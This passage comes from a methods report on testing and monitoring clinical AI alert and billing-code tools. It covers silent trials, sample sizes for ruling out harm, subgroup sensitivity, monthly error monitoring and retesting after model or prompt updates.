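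The records that Marks and colleagues used took about five minutes each to read. At that pace, one physician would need about 280 hours to read 1,350 flagged and 2,000 unflagged records, and a second independent reading would double that. The hospital could save time by reading only a random sample of the flagged records, but the interval would be wider.

These intervals assume that the reviewers are always right. If they wrongly see an error in just 1% of sound records, about five of the six "missed errors" could be mistakes, and the true sensitivity would be near 96%. If either of two physicians sees an error in an unflagged record, both should therefore read it, and a third should settle any disagreement. The reviewers should receive the records in random order, with no sign of which ones the system flagged. According to the paraphrase of STARD-AI in *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for testing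 software that detects AI-written text, studies should report whether the people applying the reference standard knew the test results. They should also distinguish thresholds chosen in advance from those chosen later.

### Putting a limit on rare harm

Reviewers may read thousands of alerts without finding a dangerous one. If they find none in *n* alerts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate is:

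upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

For 3,000 alerts, this gives about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. If 1 alert in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A higher rate would make seeing none even less likely.

A rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high. At half that rate, a clinic network that sent 1,000 alerts a day would send a dangerous one every two days on average, and the alert system would have a 22% chance of passing this test. The limit also holds only if reviewers recognize every dangerous alert. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 1 in 500.

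The test is still demanding compared with how earlier systems performed. Agweyu and colleagues found a major danger in 37 of 1,469 answers from the first version of AI Consult. At that rate, reviewers would find about 76 such answers in 3,000.

### Ruling out harm in a randomized trial

A review that finds no problems suggests that the model's advice is safe, but it doesn't show what happens when clinicians act on that advice. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for studying a model's behavior and randomized trials for measuring its effect on patients. A trial that aims to rule out harm needs a margin, which is the largest increase in bad outcomes that the hospital is willing to accept as still possible after the trial.

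Suppose treatment fails for 2% of patients without alerts and the margin is 0.5 percentage points. The trial would then have to show that failure with alerts is below 2.5%. If the alerts make no difference, the number of patients needed in each arm is:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here *p* is the failure rate and *d* is the margin. Setting *z₁* to 1.96 gives a one-sided 2.5% risk of wrongly ruling out the harm, and setting *z₂* to 1.28 gives a 90% chance of correctly ruling it out if the alerts are neutral.

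n = 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.005² ≈ 16,500

This would be enough if the trial assigned each patient separately. Clinicians can't easily forget what an alert taught them, so trials usually assign clinicians instead. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, and each one therefore adds less information. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. With *m* patients per clinician, the trial has to be larger by this factor:

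design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 91 patients per clinician, about the average in the Kenyan trial, and an assumed correlation of 0.01, the factor is 1.9, so each arm needs about 31,000 patients and 344 clinicians. The sample size is sensitive to the assumed correlation. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* planned with a factor of 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.006 and would reduce the sample to about 25,000 patients per arm.

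Running a trial for longer lets each clinician see more patients, which reduces the number of clinicians needed, but never below *n* × ρ, or 165 per arm in this example. Penda had about 50 per arm, so it could not have met this standard on its own however long the trial lasted. Several hospitals or clinic networks would have to run the trial together.

If the alerts help, the trial would need fewer patients than calculated. For example, if they cut failure from 2% to 1.5%, about 3,600 patients per arm would be enough before the clustering correction, or 6,900 after it.

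The protocol must state both the margin and the method of analysis. The Kenyan trial set no margin. The upper limit of its adjusted interval was one extra failure per 1,000 patients, which would be within a margin of five per 1,000. But the interval from the raw counts reaches about seven, which would be outside that margin, even without a correction for clustering. A team that chose its analysis after the trial could therefore reach either conclusion.

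### Testing how clinicians respond

Supervised use should start with a small group. In Kenya, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. Vasey and colleagues want early studies to report how users' performance changes with experience. That information helps a hospital decide when to start the main comparison.

DECIDE-AI has an item on how often users agree with the system. For condition 5, that number is useful only if reviewers first sort the alerts into correct and wrong ones, because users should agree with correct alerts and reject wrong ones. Planting false alerts about real patients would be unethical, so the hospital would have to use simulated cases or study the mistakes the system makes on its own.

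The system should also run for the clinicians in the comparison group, but without showing them its alerts. Reviewers can then compare how often errors went uncorrected in the two groups for visits with no alert. If uncorrected errors are more common among clinicians who knew there was no alert, the lack of an alert may be giving them false reassurance. The comparison is imperfect because clinicians who use the system may write their notes differently and so change which visits it flags.

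For the main trial, researchers can follow the SPIRIT-AI checklist when they write the protocol and the CONSORT-AI checklist when they report the results. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, the items specific to AI include the algorithm's version, how input data are handled, how people and the system interact, and how errors are analyzed.

### Patient groups and sites

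A sample large enough for the whole hospital may provide almost no information about a small group. Suppose a group accounts for 10% of the 10,000 visits in the silent trial. The system finds 40 errors in the group, and physicians review 50 of the group's 865 unflagged records and find no errors. The observed sensitivity is 100%, but the upper limit for 0 out of 50 is 5.8%, or about 50 missed errors among the 865 records, so sensitivity in this group could be as low as 40 / (40 + 50), or 44%.

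The hospital should draw extra records from small groups and weight the results when it calculates the overall figure. The groups should cover differences in age, sex, ethnicity, language, ward and site. The hospital should also report separate results for notes written with an AI scribe. If a group has too few patients for a useful test, the hospital should not record the absence of a visible difference as a pass. It can instead pool data with other hospitals or monitor the tool more closely for that group.

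STARD-AI includes an analysis of errors, bias and fairness, but does not set a maximum acceptable gap between groups. One option is to apply the same minimum to every group. For alerts, sensitivity for serious errors would then have to be above 50% in each group, even if the hospital's average is far higher.

### Monitoring and retesting

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that there is little direct evidence on how health organizations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in routine use. The health workers in Nigeria hardly ever reported a model error during a visit, so counting complaints is not enough and the hospital has to keep reviewing random samples.

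Suppose 5% of the codes on final bills were wrong during supervised use, and reviewers now check 200 codes a month. If the error rate hasn't changed, they should find about ten wrong codes a month, with a standard deviation of about three. If the hospital investigates whenever the count reaches 20, it would have a false alarm in fewer than 1% of months. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the count would reach 20 in just over half of months, so the hospital would probably notice within two or three months. It would notice sooner with a larger monthly sample.

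A second language model could read many more records than people can. But a model that helps decide when to suspend a tool becomes part of the clinical system, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests testing such models in a silent trial of their own. Human reviewers should keep checking a random sample, partly because two models may miss the same errors.

These results are of little use unless the hospital knows which version of the tool produced them. The hospital should record the tool's model, prompt, settings, alert threshold and code list, and its contract should forbid the vendor from changing any of them without notice. The Kenyan trial used a fixed release of GPT-4o and kept its prompt under version control. Even so, a temporary configuration error gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool.

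A small change to a prompt can have a large effect. When Yock and colleagues removed one instruction about the order of steps for external cause codes, GPT-5.2's score on common injury and external cause codes fell from 32% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same with and without the instruction. The test was small, but it suggests that hospitals should test prompt edits too.

| Change | What to repeat |
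|---|---|
| Yearly code update | Past records that need new or changed codes, then a short silent trial |
| New prompt, threshold or minor model version | A fixed set of past records, then a silent comparison with the old version |
| New record system or note-writing software | Silent trial |
| New department or hospital | Past records and a silent trial there, then a supervised start |
| New kind of model, or a move from suggestions to acceptance by default | All stages |
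| Monthly errors above the limit | Suspend the tool, find the cause, then repeat the tests that could have revealed it |

### Trials that outlast the model

One objection to this plan is that the model may be obsolete before the trial ends. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) cites Rosenthal and colleagues, who argue that a single trial of a frozen model no longer suits systems that keep changing. They propose letting the model change during a trial, under the trial's supervision and with continuous monitoring.

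The Kenyan trial, for example, tested GPT-4o, and its team calls the result a "temporal benchmark" because newer models are likely to do better. Enrollment took only 12 weeks, but the journal accepted the paper nearly 11 months later. Hospitals that run their own trial can use the results as soon as follow-up ends.

The DECIDE-AI experts disagreed about changing a system during a study. Vasey and colleagues accept changes in early studies if the researchers make them safely and report them, but consider them questionable in a comparative trial unless the protocol provides for them. A hospital could do the same, improving the alerts during the first weeks of supervised use and then keeping one version unchanged for the main comparison.

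After the trial, repeated silent trials can test small updates. The old and new versions run on the same visits, and reviewers read only the records that one version flagged and the other did not. Suppose both flag 1,230 of 10,000 visits, the old version alone flags another 120, and the new one alone flags 110. Reviewers confirm 20 errors among the 120 and 40 among the 110. The new version finds 20 more errors and sends 30 fewer false alerts, and the reviewers have read 230 records instead of thousands. They don't need to search for errors that both versions missed, because those don't affect the difference between the versions.

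If the two versions flag nearly the same visits at nearly the same time, the trial's findings about patients probably still apply. That is less certain if the new version words its messages differently, since a more persuasive explanation could lead clinicians to follow wrong advice more often. The hospital should also compare the messages and test them with clinicians on simulated cases.

A vendor's version number is a poor guide to whether an update is small, as the drop from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 on MedCode showed. The share of alerts that change is a better measure. In the example, alerts changed for 230 of the 1,460 visits that either version flagged, or 16%. A hospital might require a new period of supervised use if the share exceeds 20%.

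An update that changes 10% of the alerts passes, but after several such updates the system may send quite different alerts from the version in the trial. The hospital should compare each new version with the one from the trial, not just with its immediate predecessor. If the vendor has withdrawn the trial version, the hospital can run the new one on the trial's records and compare its alerts with the original ones, if it kept them.
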